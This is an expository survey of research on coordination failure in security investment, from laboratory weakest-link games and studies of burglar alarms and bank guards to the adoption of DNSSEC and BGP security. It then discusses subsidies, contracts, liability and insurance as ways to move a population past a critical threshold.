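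Leaders have a harder time getting a group to coordinate once it has failed to do so. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, studied a weakest-link game in which the benefits of coordination were small compared with the cost of effort. In some groups a leader suggested a choice, and in others the leader chose first while the rest watched. Neither kind of leader got failed groups to coordinate for long. When groups had a leader from the start, about 30–40% avoided falling to the lowest effort level.

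Dong and colleagues also asked followers how they would respond to every possible suggestion or first move. A sizeable minority would always choose the lowest number. If a group includes one such person, the lowest number is everyone else's best reply too, so a leader who set a good example would have lost money. Some leaders also did not follow their own advice.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe experiments by Brandts and Cooper in which firms made up of a manager and four workers began with a record of poor coordination. Paying a bonus for success helped, but a large bonus worked no better than a small one. When managers could also send messages, the messages helped more than the bonus.

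Some coordination problems require only part of the group to act. In *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, Masiliūnas (2017) had groups of six play 33 rounds in which a safe option paid 60 points and a risky option paid 100 if enough people chose it and 5 if they didn't. The risky option was therefore worth choosing only for a player at least 58% sure that enough others would join. A high initial threshold led every group to fail to coordinate on the risky option. Masiliūnas then lowered the threshold and let players pay to show the others what they had chosen. When this cost little, half of the groups began coordinating on the risky option, and when it cost a lot, none did. The groups that succeeded kept coordinating even after the threshold went back up.

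The players who did better on a separate test of planning ahead were more likely to start the recovery and to show others that they had started it. They gave up points in the short run to change what the rest of the group expected. Teaching others this way is easier to justify in a critical mass game than in a weakest-link game, because it can succeed without convincing the most reluctant person.

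### Selecting players and growing groups

In another experiment by Van Huyck and his colleagues, which Crawford describes, 18 people bid in an auction each round for nine places in the game that depended on the median choice. All eight groups reached the best equilibrium within three to five rounds, while all six groups that played without an auction settled on a worse one. The auction selected the most optimistic players, who could infer from its public price that the others also expected to earn enough to cover what they had paid. The price therefore worked as a coordination device, as the critics of global games had suggested it could.

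Weber found that starting small can also help. When groups of 12 played the weakest-link game together from the beginning, the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups. In other sessions, two people played first and others joined later, nearly always one at a time, until all 12 were playing. In nine of these sessions the newcomers knew the group's history, and five of those groups still had a lowest choice of 3 or more for at least two rounds after reaching full size. Three of the five had a lowest choice of 7. In three sessions where newcomers did not know the history, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

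A group has to grow slowly enough to preserve people's confidence. In a related experiment, Weber let four managers decide when to add people, and all four expanded too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7. Weber acknowledges that the method is less useful for a group that is already large and unprotected.

### From students to firms

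The small stakes are a reason to doubt that these results apply to firms. In Shafran's basic game, the difference between everyone protecting and nobody protecting was less than four cents per player per round, and players earned an average of $9.07 for half an hour. People may pay little attention when so little depends on their choices. But larger stakes would not necessarily make the better equilibrium easier to reach. If all the payoffs in the two-airline game were multiplied by a million, an airline with a cost of 180 in the original game would still need to be 75% confident that its partner would invest. Greater care would make the airline's choice more consistent with its beliefs, but it might believe that its partner is unlikely to invest.

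Shafran's players faced a loss in 8–40% of rounds and saw the result immediately. A firm may go decades without a disaster, so it will rarely have a recent loss to react to and may learn little about whether its protection works. The laboratory result on reactions to losses is therefore better evidence of what firms might do just after an attack than of what they do in ordinary years.

The group-size results probably transfer best to situations that resemble the experiments. Airlines that exchange bags are few and deal with one another for years, so they are more like the fixed pairs and small groups that often coordinated. Internet users are closer to large groups of strangers. But in most security problems, one person's failure to invest does less damage than it would in the weakest-link game. In the ten-agent game, one unprotected owner reduces the value of everyone else's protection by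 a tenth, whereas in the laboratory one person choosing 1 makes everyone else's higher choice a waste of money.

Firms can also sign contracts, inspect one another's systems and refuse to deal with a partner that takes too many risks, which the players in most of these experiments could not do. Weber observes that many large organisations coordinate successfully even though large laboratory groups almost never do. The failure rates in the experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often industries fail to coordinate. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect, such as coordination becoming harder as groups grow and easier as people learn what others have done.

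## Evidence from burglary protection and Internet protocols

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows whether the players' choices are strategic complements. When households buy alarms or companies protect their Internet addresses, researchers have to infer the payoffs from what people buy and what happens to them afterwards.

### Why clustering proves little

Protected homes often stand next to other protected homes. Complementarity would produce that pattern, but so would differences in burglary risk between streets. Suppose a burglary costs 1,000 and an alarm that prevents it costs 100. A household without an alarm has a 20% chance of a burglary on one street and a 2% chance on another, whatever its neighbours do. Everyone on the first street buys an alarm and nobody on the second does, although no household's choice affects any other's.

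Wealth also clusters by neighbourhood. In *Property Crime and Private Protection Allocation within Cities*, Decreuse, Mongrain and Van Ypersele model criminals who choose a neighbourhood and can pay to compare potential victims. Comparing is more profitable where homes are richer, so households there are more likely to enter a race for protection, which drives criminals towards poorer areas. But rich households might buy more alarms even without a race, because they have more to lose.

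Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, faced the same problem with data on Italian bank branches and their security guards. They paired each branch with its nearest neighbour. Among pairs with at least one guard in 2000, more than 40% had two, about twice the share they expected by chance. They do not treat this as evidence of interaction, because neighbouring branches face the same robbers.

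Shared danger also distorts estimates of how well protection works. Across Italy, bank branches with a guard suffered only 0.4 fewer robberies a year per 100 branches than those without. The difference is small because banks post guards where robbers are active. When Maheshri and Mastrobuoni compared branches within the same 25-kilometre square, the difference rose to 4.0, and it stayed close to that in squares as small as 500 metres.

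Researchers can get around the problem in two ways. They can find something that changes the neighbours' protection without changing a household's own risk, and see whether the household changes its own protection in response. Or they can measure directly whether protection prevents more losses when the neighbours have it too.

### Alarms in Buenos Aires

*Crime protection investment spillovers* (Amodio, 2019) uses data on households in Buenos Aires, including the location of each home. Knowing of crimes against friends, relatives, acquaintances or others that had happened far from their own neighbourhood made residents more likely to buy protection. These distant crimes do not make a resident's own street more dangerous, so if the household next door also becomes more likely to buy, the resident's purchase is probably the reason.

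Amodio found that neighbours' alarms and cameras made a household significantly more likely to buy the same technology. *Crime Protection Investment Spillovers* (Amodio, 2013), an earlier version of the work, found no such effect for special door locks, bars or outdoor lighting.

In Amodio's model, criminals have to search for victims, and private protection has the two opposing effects that Shavell described: it diverts criminals towards unprotected homes and discourages them from crime. The street of ten houses had only diversion. Suppose that five of a household's nine neighbours have alarms, which leaves five houses without one, including its own:

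| Burglaries on the street per year | Chance of a burglary without an alarm | Expected loss without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody is discouraged) | 20% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50 |

Alarms are complements only if burglaries fall by a smaller proportion than the number of unprotected homes, so that the expected loss for a home without an alarm rises above the 100 it was when nobody had one. Amodio's results suggest that the supply of criminals in Buenos Aires responds little to protection, or that residents believe so. Purchases reflect what residents expect burglars to do, and those expectations may be wrong.

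The method assumes that the distant crime affects the household next door only through the neighbour's purchase. That assumption fails if the neighbour passes on the news and recommends an alarm. A neighbour's new camera might also persuade a household that the street is dangerous, or bring a salesman to its door. In either case purchases would spread without protection becoming more valuable. The result for bars is some evidence against simple copying, since bars are easy to see, but it does not rule out alarm companies selling street by street.

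A positive response also does not prove that a trap exists. Each round of responses may be smaller than the last, so the spread soon stops, as in the model of shared documents.

### Guards at Italian banks

Maheshri and Mastrobuoni took the second approach and measured the effect of guards on robberies. The Italian Banking Association gave them each bank branch's location, robberies and security measures for 2000 to 2009. The average branch had 0.07 robberies a year, and 8% of branches had a guard. The researchers divided the country into squares and examined how robberies at a branch depended on whether it had a guard and on the share of other branches in its square that had one.

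Their preferred estimates, for 500-metre squares, give the following differences from an unguarded branch with unguarded neighbours, in robberies a year per 100 branches:

| | No neighbour has a guard | Every neighbour has a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Branch without a guard | 0 | +1.9 |
| Branch with a guard | −3.4 | −4.0 |
| Robberies that a guard prevents at its own branch | 3.4 | 5.9 |

About half of the robberies that a guard deters move to unguarded bank branches nearby. Guards are complements if a guard is worth more to a branch when its neighbours have guards.

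The evidence for the increase in the bottom row is weaker than the evidence for displacement. The estimate is 2.5 more robberies, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of 5.4. Without separate time trends for each square, the estimated increase is 3.4 and statistically significant. In squares of one kilometre or more, the increase is not significant.

A guard costs about €40,000 a year. At the preferred estimates, if a robbery costs the bank more than about €1.17 million, hiring a guard pays even when neighbouring branches have none. If a robbery costs between €0.68 million and €1.17 million, it pays only when neighbouring branches have guards. (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni print a wider range, from €662,000 to €1.37 million, which does not follow from these estimates.) Similar branches in the narrower range could all have guards or all have none. The researchers think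 neighbouring branches are often similar, because they hire from the same labour market and hold similar amounts of cash.

But the money that robbers take is far too little to justify hiring a guard. In the researchers' simulations, an additional guard prevents at most about €1,000 of theft a year. Some banks hire guards anyway, presumably because they value the safety of staff and customers, or the appearance of it. Whether Italian banks face a coordination problem therefore depends on how much they value these benefits, which nobody has measured.

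Guards became rarer over the decade, and neighbouring branches became more alike. Complementarity could explain this, since each dismissal would make the remaining guards less valuable. Vaults with time locks, which limit the cash that tellers can hand over quickly, could also explain it. The head of security at the banking association credited these vaults with the fall in robberies after 2007. If the vaults also reduced the need for guards, banks would have dismissed guards regardless of what their neighbours did. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to know whether a branch became more likely to dismiss its guard after a neighbour did so for an unrelated reason, such as a change in head-office policy.

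Displacement also varies between kinds of protection. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite research finding that visible tracking devices in Mexican cars diverted thieves to unprotected cars, but also reviews finding that police patrols caused little displacement and some benefit to nearby areas. Vollaard and van Ours (2011) suggest that people may also protect their homes too little because they underestimate the chance of a burglary or fail to stick to precautions. Such households would neglect their locks even if all their neighbours had good ones.

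### Signed domain names

Internet protocols seem more likely than burglary protection to have a critical mass, because a security protocol often works only if the other end uses it too. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the Internet's directory, which turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. An attacker who forges the directory's answer can send a visitor to a false site. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the owner of a domain sign its entries so that the visitor's software can detect forgeries. The signatures form a chain in which the key for the whole directory authenticates the key of .com, which authenticates the key of example.com.

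Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, examined who would have to take part. Their account of the costs and benefits comes down to three groups:

| | Main costs | Main benefit | Whose adoption raises the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain owners | Managing keys and signing entries | Attackers cannot misdirect visitors whose software checks | Users |
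| Users | Software that checks signatures | Protection from forged answers about signed domains | Domain owners |
| Registries, which run endings such as .com | More bandwidth and memory | Less damage if someone breaks into their servers | Nobody |

Signing can also cost an owner visitors, because some people's software mishandles signed entries and can no longer reach the site.

If full protection against forgery is worth 100 a year to an owner and signing costs 20, signing is worthwhile once more than 20% of visitors have software that checks signatures. Another owner's signature helps this one only if it persuades more users to check, which makes signing more valuable for every owner. Ozment and Schechter compare these two groups to owners of video recorders and video rental shops, which needed each other.

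The feedback between signing domains and checking signatures may be weak on the users' side. Ozment and Schechter expect few individuals to ask for DNSSEC, because most do not understand the security features they already have. Users are more likely to start checking signatures because of a routine software update or an employer's decision. If so, the share of users who check hardly depends on how many domains have signatures, and owners are responding to an outside change rather than to one another. The paper's curves do not show whether this is true, because its model assumes that an adopter's benefit never falls as others adopt.

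DNSSEC avoids one obstacle that other authentication systems face. If Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice and doesn't know whether she signs her mail, he must either accept possible forgeries or reject everyone who has not adopted signatures. Rejecting them is worthwhile only once most people sign, because until then he would lose too much legitimate mail. With DNSSEC, the level above in the directory records whether a domain is signed, so a user's software can reject forgeries of signed domains and still accept unsigned ones.

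Early adoption was slow. *It could be 'make or break' time for DNS security* (Route Fifty, 2011) reported a survey that found 340% more signed zones than a year earlier. A zone is a section of the directory that one operator manages. An executive at Infoblox, the company behind the survey, said the total was still "no more than a rounding error". By the mid-2020s only a few per cent of .com names were signed, compared with roughly half or more of the names under the Dutch ending .nl and the Swedish ending .se, whose registries had given discounts for signed names.

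That contrast favours price over a threshold as the explanation for signing. Shops in both countries gain from signing only if their visitors' software checks signatures, and lower prices led Dutch shops to sign. The comparison is imperfect because Dutch shops have mainly Dutch visitors, who may be more likely to have such software. Separating the two explanations would require the share of users in each country whose software checks signatures, before and after the discounts.

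The effort of signing a domain may fall further. In *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, Misell, Steurer and colleagues studied the uptake of a method that lets the company running a domain's directory entries announce the domain's new key to the registry, so the owner need not pass it on by hand. If signing spread after such a change, the saved effort would be enough to explain it.

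### Protocols that spread without a threshold

The adoption of other protocols has also depended heavily on whether the first adopters benefit. SSH, which lets administrators control computers remotely, spread easily. Its users mostly connect to their own organisation's machines, so an organisation that adopted it got almost the full benefit at once. *Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg, 2012) similarly compares IPsec and IPv6, two standards from the same period. IPsec encrypts traffic, works with existing equipment and lets a company connect its own offices securely. IPv6 provides more Internet addresses, but it does not work directly with the older system and gave its first users few advantages. Companies adopted IPsec, while IPv6 was still struggling to gain adoption 14 years after its standardisation.

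Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts web pages and proves which site is sending them. Ozment and Schechter observed in 2006 that it had not spread much further. There were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that sites need to use it, compared with 40 million names under .com alone. Either there were too few merchants to reach the critical mass for wider adoption, or no such threshold existed.

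Most web traffic now uses HTTPS, but this can also be explained without a critical mass. Certificates had cost from $20 to almost $1,000, but from 2015 site owners could get them free. Browsers later began to label unencrypted pages as not secure, which penalised sites that had not switched. Either change would have raised adoption even if no site owner had cared how many others used HTTPS.

### Checking who may announce an address

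The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP does not check these claims. In April 2010 a faulty China Telecom router announced some 50,000 address blocks belonging to other networks, and some of their traffic may have passed through China as a result.

*Route-origin validation* uses a certified database that lists which network may announce each block of Internet addresses. The holder of a block publishes a record, and other networks discard announcements that contradict it. A record protects its holder only as far as other networks check announcements, so publishing becomes more worthwhile as checking spreads, and checking becomes more worthwhile as more holders publish. As with DNSSEC, the complementarity is between those who publish and those who check.

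One network's checks can lower or raise the value of another's. A network whose suppliers already discard false announcements will receive few of them, so its own checks add little and are a strategic substitute for theirs. But a network that checks can still hand its traffic to a neighbour that has believed a false announcement, so its checks protect it better if the neighbour checks too. Which effect is larger probably depends on a network's position. A small network behind one careful supplier has little reason to check.

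However, the first participants do not have to wait for everybody else, because one large network that checks announcements against the database protects its customers as soon as some records exist. Goldberg wrote in 2012 that the database was finally being deployed, but slowly. By 2024 its records covered about half of the older-style (IPv4) address blocks that networks announced.

The database cannot stop an attacker who falsely claims to have a direct connection to the rightful network. *Path validation* can, because every network along a route signs the announcement. It is a much purer case of complementarity, since a network can verify a route only if all the networks on it have adopted path validation. In simulations by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, the share of secure routes was slightly below the square of the share of networks that had adopted.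 With a tenth of networks taking part, about 1% of routes would be secure, and a new adopter would gain secure routes to roughly a tenth of destinations. With nine-tenths taking part, those shares would be about 80% and roughly nine-tenths.

Networks have hardly deployed path validation, while route-origin records have spread widely. Path validation's dependence on other adopters could explain this difference, but so could its processing burden, because it requires routers to sign and verify every message.

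*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated the choices of Internet service providers motivated by security. Gill and her colleagues doubted that security would be enough and looked for a commercial motive. They proposed that networks with path validation choose the secure route whenever two routes are otherwise equally good. Providers earn money by carrying customers' traffic, so adopters would win business from non-adopters. Providers would also install a simplified version of path validation for customers that carry no traffic for others. These customers make up 85% of all networks.

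The simulation used a map of about 36,000 real networks. It started with ten early adopters: five large content companies and five of the best-connected providers. Every other provider adopted if doing so would increase its customer traffic by more than 5%, a threshold representing the cost of adopting. In the end, 85% of networks had adopted and 65% of routes were secure.

In one case, two providers could carry Sprint's traffic to the same customer equally well. The provider Sprint was not using adopted first and won the traffic. The other lost so much business in this and similar contests that it adopted three rounds later, and its traffic rose to over 125% of the starting level. By round 15, 60% of providers were secure and most of this gain had disappeared. Providers that never adopted ended up with 13% less traffic on average.

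The contest between providers resembles the one on the street with visible alarms. Each adoption harms providers that have not adopted, and many later adopters do so only to recover what they lost. Unlike widespread use of alarms, widespread adoption makes the network's users safer.

Adoption did not always reinforce itself. Gill and her colleagues prove that a provider never gains by switching path validation off if it earns from traffic it delivers to customers. If it earns from traffic it receives from customers, it can lose money because security moves traffic from a paying customer's link to another link. At least 10% of providers could then want to switch path validation off for some destination, and providers could in principle switch it on and off forever. In this case, path validation is not a game of strategic complements, even though security itself grows with adoption.

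The need for well-chosen early adopters also depended on cost. When providers required less than a 5% gain in traffic, almost any starting group led to 85% adoption. When they required 50%, even the 200 best-connected providers brought total adoption to only 53%, and 96% of the networks that adopted were customers whose providers had installed the simplified version for them. The researchers say that their model cannot predict real outcomes. It does show that a population can need well-chosen early adopters at one cost and hardly need them at another, so an adoption record is difficult to interpret without knowing the cost.

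### Telling a threshold from a falling price

Adoption can stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly, the pattern people associate with tipping, even when there is no critical mass. Suppose protection is worth 100 to every firm, whatever the others do. Costs are normally distributed across firms with a standard deviation of 20, and the average cost starts at 200 and falls by 10 a year. Adoption is then 2% after six years, 16% after eight, 50% after ten and 84% after twelve.

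Data of other kinds can separate the explanations:

| What to observe | If there is a threshold | If only costs or rules matter |
|---|---|---|
| Similar populations facing the same price | They can settle at very different levels | They settle at similar levels |
| A temporary discount that ends | Adoption stays high if it passed the threshold | Adoption falls back |
| A rule that covers only some firms | Other firms follow if the rule covers enough | Other firms do not change |
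| A rise in others' adoption for unrelated reasons | A firm becomes more likely to adopt | The firm does not change |

The second test works only if protection requires continuing money or work. A household that has bought an alarm will probably keep it after a discount ends, whether or not its neighbours have one, so only households that had not yet bought are informative. DNSSEC discounts are a better test because signing a domain name requires continuing work on its keys. If .nl owners kept signing after losing a discount, and the share of users who check signatures had risen in the meantime, a threshold would become more plausible.

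Amodio's study used the last test and found the response that complementarity predicts. Looking for a critical mass would also require repeating the estimate at different levels of adoption, because the response may be weak when few people have protection and strong when many do. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni tried to let the effect of neighbours' guards vary in this way, but their estimates became too imprecise to show whether a guard's value rose at all.

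## Policies that move a population past the threshold

A planner who finds a population below its critical mass still has to choose how to move it. In the ten-agent game, protection costs 70 and is worth buying only for an agent who expects at least six others to buy it. If nobody buys, the ten agents together expect to lose 6,513, and if everybody buys they spend 700. Almost any policy that gets them from one equilibrium to the other is therefore worthwhile, but the bill for the planner varies widely:

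| Policy | What agents receive | Cost to the planner | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal subsidy, enough for an agent acting alone | 31.3 each | 313 | Agents follow their own interest |
| Divide and conquer | 31.3, 27.0, 22.2, 16.9, 11.0 and 4.4 for six agents, nothing for four | 113 | Agents also predict how others will respond to the payments |
| Divide and conquer with charges | The same, but the last four pay 2.9, 11, 20 and 30 | 49 | The planner can charge agents who invest |
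| Equal subsidy under global-game reasoning | 4.9 each | 49 | Agents treat every number of other investors as equally likely |
| Guarantee | Compensation if fewer than six others invest | 0 | Agents believe the promise |
| Rule that makes six agents invest | Nothing | 0, apart from enforcement | The planner can compel them |

Each payment must slightly exceed the figure shown, so that agents prefer investing to staying out.

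The simplest policy is to pay each agent a subsidy of 31.3. This covers the gap between the price of protection and the 38.7 it is worth to a lone investor, so investing is worthwhile whatever the others do. Once all ten invest, however, protection is worth 100 to each of them, and they would have bought it at full price.

### Paying agents in order

Divide and conquer avoids most of that waste by putting the agents in an order. The planner offers the first agent 31.3, which is enough to make it invest even if no one else does. The second agent can see this offer and infer that the first will invest. That raises the value of its own protection to 43.0, so a payment of 27.0 is enough. The payments keep falling until six agents have joined, and the last four invest without payment.

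Segal developed this approach in 2003, and Halac gives the general result in a lecture: when externalities are increasing, no cheaper set of payments can guarantee that everybody takes part. If full investment is the only equilibrium, then "nobody invests" is not one, so some agent must be willing to invest alone, which requires a payment of 31.3. "Only that agent invests" is not an equilibrium either, so a second agent must be willing to join the first, and so on up to the tenth.

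Publishing the order saves the planner money. Paying each of the six agents enough to invest alone, which is how Kunreuther and Heal price a critical coalition, would cost 188 instead of 113. But the cheaper scheme is fragile. If the first agent ignores its offer and the others know it, the second agent's protection is worth only 38.7. Together with its payment of 27.0, that falls short of the required 70, so the second agent does not invest, and neither do those after it. To guard against this, the planner can pay each later agent as if one of those before it will fail to invest, which raises the bill to 144.

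The offers also have to be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if agents see only their own offer and an unexpected offer does not change their beliefs about the offers to others. The second agent invests because the first has a good deal, but it cannot check that the deal exists when offers are private.

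A planner who can charge agents for investing spends even less. The seventh agent gains 72.9 from protection that costs 70, so it would still invest if charged an extra 2.9, and the tenth would still invest if charged an extra 30. A company selling the product could also move the population past the threshold with introductory prices that start at 38.7 and rise to 100. It would take in 651 from ten sales, so it would need no public money if each unit cost it 65 or less.

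### Whom to pay first

When agents are identical, the planner can rank them in any order. Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, work out the best order when some agents matter more to others. They compare agents in pairs, as in a tournament. Agent A beats agent B if B gains more from A's participation than A gains from B's. If the results contain no cycles, winners rank ahead of the agents they beat and receive better terms. In a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any ranking must go against at least one result.

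In a shopping mall, a large chain store draws customers to the small shops around it, while a small shop does little for the chain. In American data, large chain stores occupy over 58% of the space but pay only 10% of the rent.

In the three-airline example from the discussion of tipping sets, airline 3 beats both of the others. Its screening adds 27 or 30 to each of their gains, and theirs adds 18 or 20 to its own. Here is what three possible orders cost, with charges as negative numbers:

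| Order | Payments | Total if the planner can charge | Total if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 38, −5, −15 | 18 | 38 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 22, 20, −15 | 27 | 42 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 22, 15, 0 | 37 | 37 |

The tournament's order is the cheapest if the planner can charge airlines as well as pay them. The total is then the three airlines' costs, which add up to 370 in any order, minus their gains. If the planner can only pay, as is usually true of a government agency that hands out grants, starting with the two small airlines is slightly cheaper. This is because Airline 3 is the most influential but also the most reluctant, and the planner can't charge the others for the extra gain they get from its screening.

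### Equal payments for equal agents

Divide and conquer pays identical agents different amounts for the same action. In the ten-agent game, one agent receives 31.3, while four receive nothing or even pay a charge. When agents differ, the largest often get the best terms. In one of Halac's examples, a firm raises money from two investors who could earn 10% elsewhere, and it minimises its costs by offering 15% to the larger investor and 10% to the smaller.

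*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) shows that a planner can induce identical agents to invest by offering them all the same subsidy if they are slightly uncertain about payoffs, as in a global game. Each agent receives the price of investing minus its average gain from investing, taken over every possible number of other investors. In the ten-agent game, the subsidy is 70 − 65.1 = 4.9. It works because each agent knows that the others receive it too, which makes them likelier to invest, which makes investing more attractive, and so on. The subsidy alone does not make investing the best choice regardless of what others do.

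The equal subsidy and divide and conquer with charges both cost exactly 49. Each total is ten times the price minus the sum of the ten gains, and the schemes differ only in how they divide it among the airlines. For two airlines with a screening cost of 180, the equal scheme pays 20 to each, while divide and conquer pays one airline 60 and charges the other 20, so both cost a net 40. Heijmans (2024) shows more generally in *Equity and Efficiency* that as uncertainty about payoffs vanishes, the cost of an equal scheme approaches that of the best unequal one.

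The choice between equal and unequal payments therefore depends on how much the planner trusts global-game reasoning. Chan (2025) proves in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that, for a large class of games including the ten-agent game, divide and conquer with charges is optimal for any planner at least as pessimistic about agents' behaviour as that reasoning implies. If agents always settle on the worst available equilibrium, paying each agent 4.9 achieves nothing, while the unequal payments still work.

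Laboratory evidence favours the equal scheme. Heijmans and Suetens (2025), in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, tested both schemes and found that subsidies designed to make the good equilibrium risk-dominant either produced more coordination or cost less than divide and conquer. Under divide and conquer, most players must rely on somebody else's response to a payment, which people in the weakest-link experiments were reluctant to do. In Shafran's experiment, however, equal and unequal subsidies did about equally well per dollar.

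Unequal payments do not in themselves seem to discourage people from coordinating. When Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2020) raised the rewards for coordination for only some players, coordination improved even among players whose rewards stayed the same. But no player's reward in that experiment was cut to raise another's, as happens when a planner divides a fixed budget. A planner can also give everyone the same chance at the larger payments, for example through the "early bird" offers Shafran suggests, which reward whoever acts first.

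Heijmans warns that if a planner commits to a generous subsidy before learning how good a measure is, the subsidy can move everybody to a measure that turns out to be the wrong choice. In one of the paper's examples, the US Navy's early preference for light-water nuclear reactors helped that design to dominate, although two rivals known at the time now appear superior. The same could happen with competing security standards.

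In Heijmans's model, people who stay out get no benefit from those who join, so full adoption stops being desirable at the same price at which it stops being an equilibrium. The danger of overpaying is smaller when protection also helps people without it. In the ten-agent game, universal protection stops being an equilibrium at a price of 100 but is worth its cost up to 651. Visible burglar alarms carry a greater danger of overpaying. On the street of ten houses, a subsidy of 18 per household could be enough to bring about the worse equilibrium, because it cuts the price from 300 to just below the average gain.

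### A promise that costs nothing if people believe it

All the subsidies above pay agents whether or not the others invest, even though an agent needs compensation only when too few do. A planner can instead promise each investor the amount by which the price exceeds the value of its protection whenever fewer than six others invest. The payment would be 31.3 to an agent who invests alone and 27.0 if one other invests, falling to 4.4 if five others do. With a small bonus on top, investing is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, so all ten invest and the planner pays only the bonus.

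The promise is credible only if the planner can pay whatever it might owe. The most it could owe in this game is 67, when exactly four agents invest and each receives 16.9. Setting aside 67 is therefore enough to make the promise safely, whereas the subsidy that gives agents the same assurance costs 313.

Segal (1999) shows that a principal can reach an efficient outcome by making each agent's deal depend on what the others report, and Chan notes that conditional contracts easily produce a single equilibrium in most models of this kind. In *The Global Climate Game*, Heijmans (2022) designs a network subsidy for climate policy that corrects the whole externality from network effects and costs nothing in equilibrium.

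Conditional contracts seem to be rare. Bernstein and Winter report that data on more than 2,500 shops in 35 American malls show no sign of rents that depend on which other shops sign. They suggest that complexity may be the reason. In security, the planner would have to verify who has invested, since members of a group could falsely claim to be protected and collect the payment.

The guarantee also becomes expensive if some agents will never join. Suppose four of the ten can't use the product and the other six invest. The six then have only five fellow investors each, and the planner owes them 26 in every period. The planner should therefore check that enough agents would invest at the full price if the others did.

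### Rules, liability and associations

If the planner requires six of the ten agents to invest, its only expense is enforcement. Six agents form a tipping set, so the other four follow, and nobody wants to stop even if the planner repeals the rule. If the rule covers only five agents, no others follow, and those five stop investing as soon as enforcement ends. The planner also can't exempt agents whose high costs it can't see, whereas those agents can turn down a subsidy.

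Kunreuther and Heal also discuss making those who fail to protect themselves liable for the harm they pass on. In the example of two airlines with a screening cost of 150, an airline whose bag destroys its partner's plane would have to pay for the loss. If the victim can always prove where the bomb came from, an airline that screens pays 150 whatever its partner does, while one that does not screen expects to pay 600 if its partner screens and 520 if its partner does not. Screening is then always cheaper, so the trap disappears.

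Liability can eliminate the equilibrium in which neither airline screens, even if victims usually cannot prove whose bags caused the damage. An airline that screens when its partner does not is 30 worse off than if it had not screened, and it expects to lose 400 because of its partner's bags. Compensation in more than 7.5% of cases therefore covers the 30. If screening costs 300, the airlines face a social dilemma, and victims must be able to prove the source more often. Proof in 25–45% of cases turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, and proof in more than 45% makes screening the best choice whatever the partner does.

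Liability is promising where a few known companies deal with one another. It is much weaker on the Internet, where the owner of an infected computer rarely knows which contact passed on the virus. It also has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

An industry association can coordinate its members directly. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could require its members to check bags and let them refuse bags from airlines that don't. The requirement alone may be enough when costs are in the coordination range, but at higher costs, where the airlines face a social dilemma, the right to refuse bags becomes important.

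An airline could escape the trap alone by screening and refusing its partner's bags. It would pay 150 plus the profit it loses on connecting passengers, which is less than the 520 it expects to pay in the trap if the lost profit is below 370. Its partner would then have to screen to win the business back.

### When insurance raises protection

Kunreuther and Heal proposed insurance as another way to move a population past the threshold, and Bolot and Lelarge (2008), in *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security*, analysed when it would work. If everyone pays the same premium, insurance discourages protection, because an insured owner who buys protection pays its full cost while the insurer gets the benefit. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care.

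The usual remedy is to charge protected customers less. Bolot and Lelarge show that this may not be enough when risks spread between customers. Suppose the two airlines must buy full insurance and the insurer bases each premium only on that airline's own screening. To be sure of covering its claims, the insurer assumes that the partner does not screen and sets premiums equal to the expected loss: 400 for an airline that screens and 520 for one that doesn't. Screening then saves 120 and costs 150, so neither airline screens, whatever it expects the other to do. Without insurance, it was at least an equilibrium for both to screen.

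Bolot and Lelarge propose adding to these premiums a rebate for those who protect themselves and a surcharge for those who do not. A rebate and a surcharge of just over 15 each make screening the best choice for both airlines. Each airline then faces no risk, but it pays 150 for screening and almost 385 for insurance. The total of almost 535 is more than the 520 it expected to pay in the trap. The insurer keeps the whole saving unless competition or a regulator makes it return the money.

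If insurance is voluntary and airlines care only about expected costs, the rebate has to exceed 30. An airline that expects its partner not to screen can then screen and buy insurance for a total of slightly less than 520. If its partner does screen, it screens too and doesn't buy insurance. Both therefore screen and neither buys a policy. The insurance in effect guarantees an airline against being the only one to invest. But an insurer would lose money on every policy it sold to a screening airline whose partner did not screen, so commercial insurers have little reason to offer it without a subsidy.

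Bolot and Lelarge extend the analysis to larger networks with a threshold and conclude that insurance can push users over it, provided that insurers charge more to users who don't protect themselves. Insurers may find this hard to sustain, because they have to inspect customers' security and a rival can attract unprotected customers by dropping the surcharge. Bolot and Lelarge cite Hofmann, who found that a compulsory monopoly insurer that sets premiums this way can achieve more protection than competing insurers. A single insurer pays for every loss, so it benefits when one customer's protection keeps another safe. Any insurer also faces more risk because a virus can hit many customers at once.

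### Temporary and permanent support

In the ten-agent game, the planner can stop paying once everyone has invested. In general, temporary support has a lasting effect only if the incentive to adopt rises with adoption and the population gets past its critical mass.

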